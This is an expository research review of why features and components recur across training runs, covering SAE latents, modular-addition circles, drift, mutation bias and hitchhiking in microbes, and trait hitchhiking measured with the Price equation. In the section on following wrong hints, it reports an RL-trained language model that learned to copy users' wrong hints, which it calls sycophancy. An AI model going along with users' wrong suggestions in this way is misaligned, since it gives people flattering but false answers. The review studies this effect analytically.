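The masking experiment tests whether frequency explains why stable latents are important. That is a separate question from why they *recur*, which frequency may explain. In the artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues, most SAEs recovered little besides the most frequent features. The same could happen in GPT-2, whether or not the model relies on those features to predict the next token.

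Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop this idea mathematically. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a large fixed set, which they call atoms:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the list of activations for text x, a_i is the direction of atom i, z_i(x) is how strongly atom i is present, and M is the number of atoms. For any text, most of the z_i(x) are zero. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to represent every atom approximately recovers the most prevalent ones, and a larger SAE adds rarer ones.

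Even for a small SAE, keeping features separate can be more efficient than merging those that often occur together. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". Once that person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. The argument depends on the features sometimes occurring apart, and an SAE could not separate two that always occur together.

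One test of the theory used SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 percent.

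These comparisons change the size of the SAE or its data, so they are more demanding than a change of seed. If the theory is right and rare features are harder to find again, the share of stable latents should tend to fall as SAEs get wider. The shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report for nine layers only partly fit this prediction:

| Model and layer | Stable with 16,384 latents | Stable with 32,768 | Stable with 65,536 |
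|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

In seven of the nine layers, the widest SAEs have a smaller share of stable latents than the narrowest, though in one of those layers the difference is less than a percentage point. In the fourth layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, the widest SAEs have a larger share. The *number* of stable latents increases in every layer because the widest SAEs have four times as many latents. This agrees with the prediction that larger SAEs find more of the same features, although some of the additional latents could be near duplicates.

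Comparing latents that are active equally often would be a more direct test. If stable and unstable latents differed only in frequency, latents with the same frequency should have similar recurrence rates. The averages of 0.44 and 0.18 percent don't show whether this is true, because the two groups' frequencies could overlap a great deal or hardly at all. Any result for latents won't apply directly to neurons, since universal neurons are active less often than others.

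### Which steps the studies took

None of the four main studies takes every step from recurrence to selection:

| Study | What was retrained | Null for chance | Test of effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Language models, 5 runs | Randomly rotated neurons | Interventions on selected neurons |
| Trott | Language models, 9 runs per size | Early checkpoints only | None |
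| Bali and colleagues | Language models, 50 or 5 runs | None | Ablation of individual heads |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | SAEs only, 96 runs | GPT-2 with random weights | Masking of groups of latents |

All four studies repeat some kind of training and match components across runs. Gurnee and colleagues come closest to a complete count for retrained models, but they have only five runs and no general test of the components' importance. Gerasimov and colleagues have the best evidence that recurring components matter more, but only for a single GPT-2 model.

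Ruling out passengers would require blocking a component during training, which none of the four did. The other gaps are easier to fill. Researchers could use the 50-run collections that Bali and colleagues trained to estimate how many matches to expect by chance and to test the effect of removing similar heads together, without training any new models.

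## How do drift and ease of formation distort the count?

Drift usually makes recurrence rates too low, because different runs can learn different components that do the same job. Ease of formation makes them too high, because a component that forms easily can appear in many runs even if it does little to lower the loss. Small networks that learn arithmetic show drift most clearly, since researchers can list all the components that could do the job. The best evidence on ease of formation comes from microbes.

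### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network must add a and b and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. It receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn from examples how they relate.

Networks that master this task arrange the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency k puts the number t at the point

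(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

With frequency k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, as on a clock face. With k = 2, each number is two places further round than the one before. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle, so there are (p − 1)/2 different circles when the modulus p is odd.

If p is prime, no single circle is better than another, because renaming every number t as kt, with the same wrap-around, turns the circle of frequency 1 into the circle of frequency k and keeps every sum correct. So chance largely determines which circles a network ends up with.

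Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed the circles through training. They measured the strength of each one in the network's embeddings as

‖Σ E_t e^(−2πikt/p)‖², summed over all numbers t

where E_t is the list of numbers that represents t. Random embeddings contain every frequency at roughly the same strength. By the end of training, only three to five circles remained, and the others had shrunk almost to nothing. The survivors did real work. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the network could not do the task. With two circles left, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

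Circles that started strong were more likely to survive. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained each one 50 times, varying the rest of the network and the data. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. They then edited the initial embeddings to strengthen or weaken a single circle. It nearly always survived when it started much stronger than the rest, and rarely when it started much weaker. The edit changed where training started but not which solutions were available, so the circle's initial strength caused the difference in survival.

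They also report that a simple classifier could predict which circles would survive with 83.8 percent accuracy, based on each circle's strength and growth after four training steps. This is much weaker evidence than the editing experiment, because a classifier that always predicts failure would be about as accurate. They used a modulus of 59, which gives 29 circles, and if three to five survive, always predicting failure is right 83 to 90 percent of the time.

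A head start doesn't make a circle more useful, though Ding and colleagues call the strong starters the "fittest". If every run has new random embeddings, different circles get the head start in different runs, and the result is drift. If all runs share the same embeddings, the head start always goes to the same circles, which will recur although they are no better than the others. Sharing initial weights turns drift into ease of formation, which is another reason to give each replicate run fresh ones.

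### Twenty runs and 56 frequencies

A modulus of 113 has 56 possible circles. Suppose that 20 runs with fresh initial weights each keep five of them at random. A given frequency would then appear in 20 × 5/56, or about 1.8 runs on average. The probability that it appears in at least m runs is

Σ C(20, j) × (5/56)^j × (51/56)^(20−j), summed over j = m to 20

| Runs in which the frequency appears | Probability for a given frequency | Expected number among 56 frequencies |
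|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.028 | 1.6 |
| 7 or more | 0.0012 | 0.07 |
| 8 or more | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The last column also gives the P-value corrected for 56 tests, where that is below one. A frequency that appeared in seven runs would narrowly miss the usual cutoff of 0.05, and one that appeared in eight would pass. Since the frequencies are equally good, probably none would appear in eight runs.

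A researcher who counted individual frequencies would therefore find no more recurrence than expected by chance, but would find circles in all 20 runs if they counted those of any frequency. Training favoured circles, and chance determined their frequencies. Each surviving circle was still favoured in its own run because it helped lower the loss there. The SAE latents that vary within a recurring subspace may be similar.

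Drift can also produce perfect recurrence when there are few alternatives and many chances to hit each one. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained a 512-neuron network on addition modulo 23, which has only 11 frequencies. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner is the one with the greatest initial strength and the best initial alignment between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

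If each of the 512 neurons picked one of the 11 frequencies at random, a given frequency would be missing from the whole network with probability (10/11)^512, which is less than one in a billion billion, so every frequency would recur in every run. With only 20 neurons, a given frequency would be missing from about 15 percent of runs. A perfect recurrence rate in the 512-neuron network is therefore no evidence that training favoured a frequency. The frequency may still be useful, since He and colleagues' explanation of how the network adds relies on the full set.

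### Drift at the lowest loss

Chance continues to affect a network after it has reached its lowest loss. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's response to a smell can change over days even though the animal still recognizes it, and they call this representational drift. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows how ordinary training can have the same effect.

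Their network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights U, and then multiplies the result by a second matrix W. Its task is to reproduce the input, and a penalty keeps the weights small. The output is

WUx = (WQ)(Q⁻¹U)x

for any invertible matrix Q. If Q is a rotation, the penalty stays the same too. The solutions with the lowest loss therefore form a continuous surface, and the activations of the middle layer differ from one point on it to the next.

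Each training step uses one random example, which pushes the weights slightly off this surface. The gradient pulls them back towards the surface, but not towards the point they started from, so over time they wander along it at random. For inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, the activations for a given input rotate at the rate

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the learning rate reduces the drift per step to an eighth. If this holds more generally, runs that lower the learning rate towards the end should drift very little in their last stages.

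Common inputs drift more slowly. According to the formula for high-dimensional data, an input that makes up half of all examples drifts at about 46 percent of the speed of the others. Common features might therefore be more stable during training for reasons unrelated to how much each use improves the predictions.

This kind of drift could hide recurrence among copies fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. In the model of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, all activations rotate together, so their directions change but the angles between them barely do. After long fine-tuning at a high learning rate, matching components in different copies might no longer point in the same direction, even though the network works exactly as before. Comparing how each copy arranges the inputs relative to one another would avoid the problem. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov expect nonlinear networks to drift as well but did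 not test any. Such networks usually apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which prevents free rotation, so their drift may be more limited.

### When the alternatives differ

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one of them, the network has to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and work out which of the 120 possible permutations results. The networks learn a matrix ρ(a) for each permutation a, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. They then score each possible answer c by

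tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. No wrong answer scores higher than the right one, though with some sets of matrices a wrong answer can tie with it. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle.

Chughtai and colleagues found this method in networks trained on seven tasks, with two architectures and four seeds each. The sets of matrices, called representations, varied from seed to seed. To measure this variation, the researchers trained 50 networks on the permutations of five objects. The two most common representations were "sign", a single number, +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest, and "standard", which uses four-by-four matrices. One six-dimensional representation never appeared.

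Some of these alternatives are more useful than others, but the count doesn't rank them by usefulness. The "standard_sign" representation is the standard one with the signs of the matrices for odd permutations reversed. It performs better for the same total size of weights, yet networks learned it less often than the standard one. The standard representation may be easier to form. But the sign representation usually forms first, so the more relevant comparison may be how much each of the two adds to a network that already has the sign representation.

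The sign representation forms early and consistently, although it can't solve the task alone because it only separates even permutations from odd ones. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, removing it from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0009, while removing the standard representation raised the loss to 7.55. The sign representation may recur because it is simple, because it lowers the loss early in training, or both.

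### Mutation bias

Some mutations arise more often than others, which has let biologists measure how ease of formation affects recurrence. DNA has four letters, and each can change into any of the other three. One of these changes is a transition (A to G or C to T, or the reverse), and the other two are transversions. If each change were equally likely to arise and to be beneficial, there would be one transition for every two transversions, a ratio of 0.5. Transitions typically arise two to five times as often as this ratio implies.

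Stoltzfus and McCandlish tested whether this bias affects which beneficial mutations recur in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (2017). From published studies, they collected protein changes that had evolved independently at least twice and had evidence of a benefit besides the recurrence itself. In laboratory experiments, 63 such changes occurred 389 times in total. Of these occurrences, 304 were transitions, while a transition-to-transversion ratio of 0.5 would predict about 130. In nature, 132 of 231 occurrences were transitions, while the same ratio would predict 77.

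Passenger mutations could be responsible, since they would also tend to be transitions. But to explain the laboratory result, more than half of the 63 changes would have to be passengers. Alternatively, transitions could be more beneficial than transversions. Fitness measurements show little difference between the two overall, but Stoltzfus and McCandlish acknowledge that these studies can't rule out a difference among the rare beneficial mutations.

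The bias matters most when beneficial mutations are rare, because the first one to become common then usually takes over before a rival arises. In that case, the probability that mutation i is the one that spreads is

u_i f_i / Σ u_j f_j, summed over all beneficial mutations j

where u_i is how often the mutation arises and f_i is its chance of spreading once it has arisen. Suppose there are two beneficial mutations. One is twice as likely to spread, but the other arises ten times as often. The less useful one will then take over in 10/12, or 83 percent, of populations. When beneficial mutations are common, several compete at once and the most useful one usually wins.

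Useful alternatives may never appear in the count if they are hard to form. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which *Pseudomonas* bacteria evolved wrinkled colonies that gave them better access to oxygen, usually by one of three genetic routes. When researchers eliminated all three, the bacteria evolved the same trait by 13 other routes, which were about as beneficial but had much lower mutation rates.

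### A hotspot built and broken

Another experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria changed how easily a mutation arises without changing what it does. In *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* (2021), Horton, Flanagan and colleagues used bacteria that could not swim because they lacked a gene needed to control their flagella. On soft agar, swimming gives the bacteria access to fresh nutrients, so selection strongly favors any mutation that restores it. In 23 of 24 populations of one strain, the same DNA letter in the gene *ntrB* changed. By the usual calculation, this would be overwhelming evidence of selection for that particular change.

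However, the common mutation was no better than other mutations in *ntrB*. Bacteria with those mutations spread about as fast. When the researchers put three mutants on the same plate, the common one reached the edge first in four of 15 trials, and the other two did so in eight and three. When they added the common mutant three hours after the others, it never reached the edge first.

A second strain almost never evolved this way, although its version of the protein is very similar. Near the hotspot, the two strains' genes differed at six letters that do not affect the protein. Horton and colleagues swapped these letters between the strains:

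| Strain | Populations with the hotspot mutation, original DNA | After six silent changes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23 of 24 | 0 of 8 |
| Second | 0 of 22 | 8 of 10 |

The researchers also inserted the hotspot mutation directly into the altered first strain. The bacteria swam roughly as well as before, so the mutation still worked. The silent changes had made it arise less often, possibly by changing how the DNA strand folds, though this mechanism is unproven.

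Selection acted throughout this experiment, because only bacteria that regained the ability to swim could spread. The hotspot mutation was beneficial, but so were the alternatives, so its recurrence in 23 of 24 populations did not show that selection preferred it. Horton and colleagues could tell whether selection preferred it only because they measured each mutation's benefit separately from its recurrence.

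### Head starts in neural networks

In networks, components that form easily can recur even when they are useless. Ding and colleagues report that without weight decay all the circles survive, yet the network fails on sums it did not see in training. The circles were already present in the random embeddings, so every frequency would have a recurrence rate of 100 percent in networks that had not learned to add.

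The scale of the initial weights can also affect which component wins. In a simple model, two components can do the same job, and each grows exponentially from an initial strength x at a rate g. The time a component takes to reach full strength, which we can set to 1, is

T = ln(1/x) / g

A component's growth rate reflects how much it lowers the loss as it grows, and a component that starts stronger has less growing to do. When two components can reduce the same part of the loss, the one that forms first reduces it, and training no longer strengthens the other.

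| Component | Initial strength | Growth rate | Time to full strength | Time if all initial strengths are 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| B | 0.01 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

A wins with the larger initial weights because of its head start, but the smaller ones give B time to catch up. If the architecture gives A the same advantage in every run, reducing the initial weights could lower A's recurrence rate from near 100 percent to near zero without any change in the task. Real training is more complicated, and growth rates depend on the architecture and the optimizer as well as on usefulness.

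Architecture also changes how many components survive. Ding and colleagues found more circles in networks with larger embeddings, which raises the recurrence rate of every frequency. Chughtai and colleagues found that transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, although the transformers had more weights. Bali and colleagues found that the optimizer also affected the stability of attention heads in their models.

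Frequent tokens are harder to classify, because frequency makes a feature both easier to form and more useful. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a feature that helps with a common word lowers it more than one that helps equally with a rare word. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by making a word half as common in the training data but counting its errors twice. If the remaining examples of the word are typical, its average contribution to the gradient stays the same, but its updates become rarer and larger. Any change in how often the feature recurs would then come from noise or from how the optimizer handles rare updates, not from a change in the feature's usefulness.

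### Varying ease while the loss stays the same

The hotspot experiment suggests a test for networks in which researchers make a component easier or harder to form, leave its usefulness unchanged, and see whether it still recurs. For heads that attend to the preceding token, they could set the initial weights in one group of 20 runs so that some heads attend slightly more to that token than to others. In a second group, all heads would initially attend slightly less to it. The data and architecture would be the same in both groups, so the same solutions would be available.

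Two checks would be necessary. The finished networks in both groups should have about the same loss, since otherwise the change affected more than how easily the head forms. Where the head forms, removing it should do similar damage in both groups, just as the hotspot mutation restored swimming in both versions of the strain.

If the head formed in all 20 runs of both groups, its recurrence would not depend on that head start. If it formed in 20 runs of the first group and six of the second, much of its recurrence in the first would be due to ease of formation. The head could still be useful. Training may have favoured it in all 26 runs where it formed, and the other 14 networks may have found another way to keep track of word order. Usefulness and ease multiply in the formula for mutations, and something similar probably happens in networks, so recurrence need not be due to only one of them.

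Ding and colleagues came close to this test when they edited the initial strength of circles, but the alternatives there were equally useful by design. None of the four main studies that counted components in language models deliberately varied ease of formation in this way, so their recurrence rates combine usefulness and ease in unknown proportions.

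## How can a feature recur without being favoured?

A feature that does nothing to lower the loss can still appear in every run if something consistently ties it to a component that training favours. Comparing runs with different seeds exposes accidental ties, because they rarely repeat. But a tie that comes from the training data or the reward is present whatever the seed, so more runs only make the feature look more important.

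### Passengers in yeast

In *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974) calculated how the spread of a favourable gene affects its neighbours on the chromosome. They concluded that in populations of a million or more, this effect changes neutral variation more than drift does. Maynard Smith and Haigh followed the neutral variant that happened to be near the favourable mutation when it arose, as Barton (1998) explains in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies*. Which variant is carried along is therefore a matter of chance, but the favoured gene carries some variant along every time it spreads.

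In asexual populations, all of a cell's mutations are inherited together, however far apart they are in the genome. In *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) sequenced each population at 12 points over 1,000 generations and found 1,020 mutations, 253 of which became fixed. Mutations with unrelated functions often spread together in cohorts. A mutation's chance of fixing depended on how fast its carriers initially spread. If their carriers spread at the same speed, a neutral mutation in a fitter cell was as likely to fix as a beneficial one in a less fit cell.

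The team counted hits per gene to find the mutations responsible, which biologists call drivers. Random mutation would have produced about two genes with three or more hits, but they found 24. Only one of the 141 mutations in those genes was synonymous, compared with 19 percent of the mutations in genes with a single hit.

They then checked three mutations from one population directly. They crossed evolved cells with the ancestor to get offspring with different combinations of the mutations, and measured the growth of 80 of these offspring.

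| Mutated gene | Effect on growth | Populations with a mutation in this gene |
|---|---|---|
| *STE12* | Beneficial | 9 of 40 |
| *GAS1* | Beneficial | 3 of 40 |
| *ELO1* | None | 1 of 40 |

Counting recurrences would have identified *ELO1* as a passenger, just as the crosses did. *ELO1* had become fixed in this population, so it would have looked as successful as *GAS1* to anyone studying this population alone.

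Most mutations that succeed are passengers. Lang's group later measured 116 mutations from 11 evolved lineages and found that only about 20 percent were drivers, according to *Large-scale study of adaptation in yeast* (2017), a Lehigh University news release. In *Improved use of a public good*, an experiment on yeast that acquired roughly one new mutation per cell division, only 80 of the 1,521 mutations in 12 evolved clones (5 percent) appeared to be drivers.

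Some passengers that look neutral may be slightly harmful. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* estimates that 88 percent of mutations reduce growth by less than 1 percent, an effect too small for most tests to detect in a single mutation.

Counting recurrences also misses some drivers. Lang's group compared their measurements with earlier counts and found that the counts had missed mutations that were rare or had small effects. They also found two mutations that sped up growth together but had little effect separately, so a test of either one alone would have classified it as a passenger.

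### Passengers that recur

Cooper regards parallel changes in replicate populations as overwhelming evidence of strong selection on whatever changed. In *Evolutionary Changes after Translational Challenges Imposed by Horizontal Gene Transfer*, Bedhomme, Amorós-Moya and colleagues (2019) also treat parallel evolution as a sign of adaptation, but one change that recurred in their bacteria was probably a passenger.

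In one experiment, 18 populations of *E. coli* with a newly added antibiotic-resistance gene evolved for 1,000 generations. In 11 of them, a mobile piece of DNA called IS10 inserted itself into *mutL* or *mutS*, two genes that cells use to repair errors in their DNA. Without working repair, the bacteria mutated much faster. These populations had a median of 67 mutations in their genes, compared with four in the others.

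*Competition and fixation of cohorts of adaptive mutations under Fisher geometrical model* gives the usual explanation for the success of such "mutators". Their high mutation rate makes them more likely to acquire a rare beneficial mutation, and they then spread along with it. If this is what happened in the 11 populations, the broken repair genes were passengers with a recurrence rate of 61 percent. They could recur because, unlike an accidental neighbour such as the *ELO1* mutation, they made their own drivers more likely to arise.

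IS10 may also insert easily at these sites. In five populations with a disrupted *mutL*, it had inserted at only two positions, three times at one and twice at the other. The disruption may therefore recur because it forms easily and hitchhikes, without any direct benefit from losing DNA repair.

### What ties features together in a network

Two features can become tied because they share a neuron. Victor Lecomte and his colleagues showed in small networks that this can happen even when there are enough neurons to give each feature its own. Two features may by chance both start with strong weights on the same neuron, and training then strengthens both weights. They call this incidental polysemanticity, because a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things.

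A neuron can respond to both French and dates without the combination serving any purpose. Each response may be useful by itself, with only the pairing accidental. A useless response can also grow by sharing a neuron with a useful one.

Recurrence across seeds is good at exposing this kind of tie. If n features each settle on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

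n(n − 1) / (2m)

If each run starts from fresh initial weights, with 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron in each run. But any particular pair would share one in only one run in 1,000. Over 20 runs, about one of the 4,950 possible pairs would share a neuron in two runs, and probably none would in three.

Correlations in the data are harder to expose because all replicate runs use the same data. If angry reviews usually contain exclamation marks, they do so whatever the seed. A simple model shows what can follow. Suppose a network predicts a target as

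w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ measures anger and x₂ measures exclamation marks. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the target is simply x₁. Both weights start at zero. If t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and training minimizes half the average squared error in small steps, the weight on exclamation marks is

w₂ = (e^(−(1−r)t) − e^(−(1+r)t)) / 2

| Correlation r | w₂ at t = 1 | w₂ at t = 10 | w₂ at t = 100 |
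|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The best final value of w₂ is zero in all three cases. Exclamation marks are useful at first as a stand-in for anger, so training favours this weight for a while. It later becomes a vestige, which takes a long time to disappear if the correlation is very high. With a correlation of 0.99, the weight at t = 10 would be present in every run at almost half the strength that w₁ eventually reaches.

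Correlated data can even give a high recurrence rate to a feature that no network contains. If the networks represent dates but not numbers in general, and most numbers in the test sentences belong to dates, a search for a number neuron will find the date neuron in every run.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its outputs, so it can also reinforce traits that don't affect the reward. For example, an answer to a maths problem may be correct, short and polite. Even if the reward depends only on correctness, training makes the whole answer more likely. If correct answers tend to be short and polite, training therefore also increases brevity and politeness.

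### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, measured this last kind of tie. They use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. In their version, the population consists of all possible pairs of a prompt x and an output a. The trait score s(x, a) measures some property of the pair, such as politeness. If P(x, a) is the pair's probability, the model's trait level is the average score:

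T = E[s] = Σ P(x, a) s(x, a), summed over all pairs

A training step changes the probability of each pair from P to P′. The ratio w = P′/P is the counterpart of biological fitness, since a pair with w = 2 becomes twice as common. The average of w under the old probabilities is 1, provided the step doesn't make a previously impossible output possible.

The score itself can also change, from s to s′ = s + Δs. If we weight the old pairs by w, we get the new average, so

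ΔT = E[ws′] − E[s]

= E[ws] − E[s] + E[wΔs]

= Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs]

The last step works because E[w] is 1, so E[ws] − E[s] equals E[ws] − E[w]E[s], which is the covariance of w and s. Cov(w, s), the selection term, is positive if training makes high-scoring outputs more common. E[wΔs], the transmission term, captures changes in the score of the same output. This term is zero for a trait of the text itself, such as politeness, because the same text is equally polite whichever version of the model wrote it. For an internal feature, the term can be large, because the same text may activate the feature more or less strongly after training.

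Suppose half of a model's outputs are polite, and an internal feature has a value of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. A training step raises the share of polite outputs to 60 percent but lowers the feature's value on them to 0.9. For polite outputs, w is 1.2, and the selection term is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The transmission term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The feature's average rises by 0.04, from 0.50 to 0.54.

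The selection term is a covariance, so it does not distinguish a trait that increases reward from one that only accompanies such a trait. It measures what Sober calls selection *of* a trait.

### A trait that earns nothing

Soubki and colleagues first built a small artificial system in which they knew what caused the reward. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible outputs each. Every output had a random quality z, and the probability of reward depended only on z. Each output either had the trait or lacked it. It had the trait if

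μ + γz + √(1 − γ²) ξ > 0

where ξ is random noise, μ sets how common the trait is, and γ, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly it goes with quality.

They trained the system with GRPO, a method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Averaged over five seeds, the trait had become more common after 2,000 updates when γ was positive and less common when γ was negative. The reward function was the same in every case.

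The effect can be large. If training taught the system to always choose the best of its 16 outputs, a trait with γ = 0.5 would rise from 50 percent to about 83 percent. This would happen with nearly every seed, because γ is a property of the task.

The sum of the selection terms matched the trait's course almost perfectly, as it had to, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any change in the probabilities. Soubki and colleagues could calculate every term exactly in this small system, but a language model has too many possible outputs, so there they had to estimate the selection term from samples. Agreement between that estimate and the trait's course is evidence that the estimate is accurate, but not that hitchhiking is the right explanation, since the equation would also hold for a trait that training favoured directly.

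The equation also does not predict how training will proceed, because calculating w requires the model's probabilities both before and after the update. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting.

### Following wrong hints

The next experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, trained on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four possible answers. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In five of the six conditions, each prompt also contained a hint, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The sixth condition had no hints. Each condition was run with three seeds, for a total of 18 runs of 100 updates each.

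Soubki and colleagues tested all the models on the same 512 questions, with two different wrong hints for each. Their measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, is

D = P(answer h | hint h) − P(answer h | hint h′), averaged over questions

where h and h′ are two wrong answers. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The subtraction ensures that a model doesn't look sycophantic merely because it likes the letter B.

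| Accuracy of training hints | Reward from always copying, compared with guessing | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | – | Change near zero |
| 10% | −0.15 | Change near zero |
| 25% | 0 | Change near zero |
| 50% | +0.25 | Model follows almost every one |
| 75% | +0.50 | Model follows almost every one |
| 90% | +0.65 | Model follows almost every one |

The final estimates from the Price equation, averaged over seeds, were within 0.033 of the measured changes. But the middle column, which follows from having four options, suggests a simpler explanation than hitchhiking. Sycophancy grew where copying the hint brought more reward than guessing, and not otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a model that could already solve some of the questions, except that the hints would have to be somewhat more accurate before copying them brought more reward.

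Training therefore favoured hint-following directly in the three conditions where it grew. Soubki and colleagues still count it as a hitchhiker, which they define as any trait that changes through selection but that the reward does not explicitly target. By that definition, nearly every useful component inside a model would be a hitchhiker, since rewards rarely target components explicitly.

Part of the result fits the narrower sense of a passenger. Training never rewarded following a *wrong* hint. That behaviour spread because it came with following hints in general, and a model that can't solve the question can't tell right hints from wrong ones.

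Their opening example from biology has a similar problem. Soubki and colleagues present the male widowbird's very long tail as a trait that accompanies reproductive success without causing it. But they also describe an experiment in which Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers, and those males mated more successfully. That is evidence that the tail itself was favoured, at least by females. The foxes they discuss later are a better example. Dmitry Belyaev bred them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

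### Fifteen features inside a model

The last set of experiments measured internal features. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with two billion weights, to solve school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K, with a reward for the correct final answer. They used an existing SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the activations of layer 12. Before training, they calculated how strongly each latent's activity correlated with correct answers, and chose 15 to follow:

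- the five with the highest correlations, between 0.22 and 0.25 on new questions
- the five with the lowest, between −0.34 and −0.37
- five controls with correlations close to zero

A feature's score for an answer was its highest activation on any token in it. They trained only the layers after layer 12 so that a given text would always produce the same score, which kept the transmission term at zero. They ran the training three times, with 20 updates each time.

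Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. For the ten non-control features, the estimated and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98, and the line relating them had a slope of 1.02. A slope of 1 would mean the estimates had the right size as well as direction.

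These features became more or less active because the model wrote different answers. The weights that compute them did not change, so training did not strengthen any of them. A researcher who measured only average activity could mistake the change in the text for a change in the network.

In a second version, Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, which allowed the features' responses to change too. One feature, number 27505, shows how misleading the total can be:

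| Run | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.097 | −0.143 | −0.046 |
| 2 | +0.106 | −0.157 | −0.051 |
| 3 | +0.096 | −0.154 | −0.057 |

Texts that activated the feature became more common, but the feature responded more weakly to the same text. Its average activity fell in all three runs, even though selection on the texts pushed it up. On average, transmission was 55 percent as large as the total change for the five positively correlated features, but only 2 percent as large for the five negatively correlated ones.

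These figures for feature 27505 cover the first three updates, when the original estimates were least reliable. The model's outputs changed so much that a few of the 512 sampled answers dominated the calculation, leaving the sample worth only 6 to 12 independent answers. The researchers therefore remeasured both terms by running the old and new models on fresh answers, and the table shows those results.

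### The same direction in every run

The fresh measurements also show that repeating the training would not reveal these features as hitchhikers. For each of the 15 features, the selection term had the same sign in all three runs, and often nearly the same size. It was 0.43, 0.47 and 0.42 for the feature with the largest rise, and −0.83, −0.85 and −0.81 for the one with the largest fall.

Even the controls, chosen because they did not correlate with reward, all fell in all three runs, though the uncertainty range included zero in two of the 15 measurements. So components that did not correlate with reward before training could still be under selection.

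Answer length might explain this. A longer text gives every feature more chances to reach a high value, so if training shortened the answers, most scores would fall. The grading program used the last answer it found, and a model without chat training may continue past its answer and invent another problem, which would usually lose it the reward. If so, training favoured stopping in time, and at least some of the 15 features changed only as a side effect. This is a guess, but it fits the early plateau and the falling controls.

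It is also unclear which of the ten other features are passengers in the narrower sense, since some may help the model do the arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues did not block any of the ten, so their experiment shows that untargeted features recur reliably but does not show that useless ones do.

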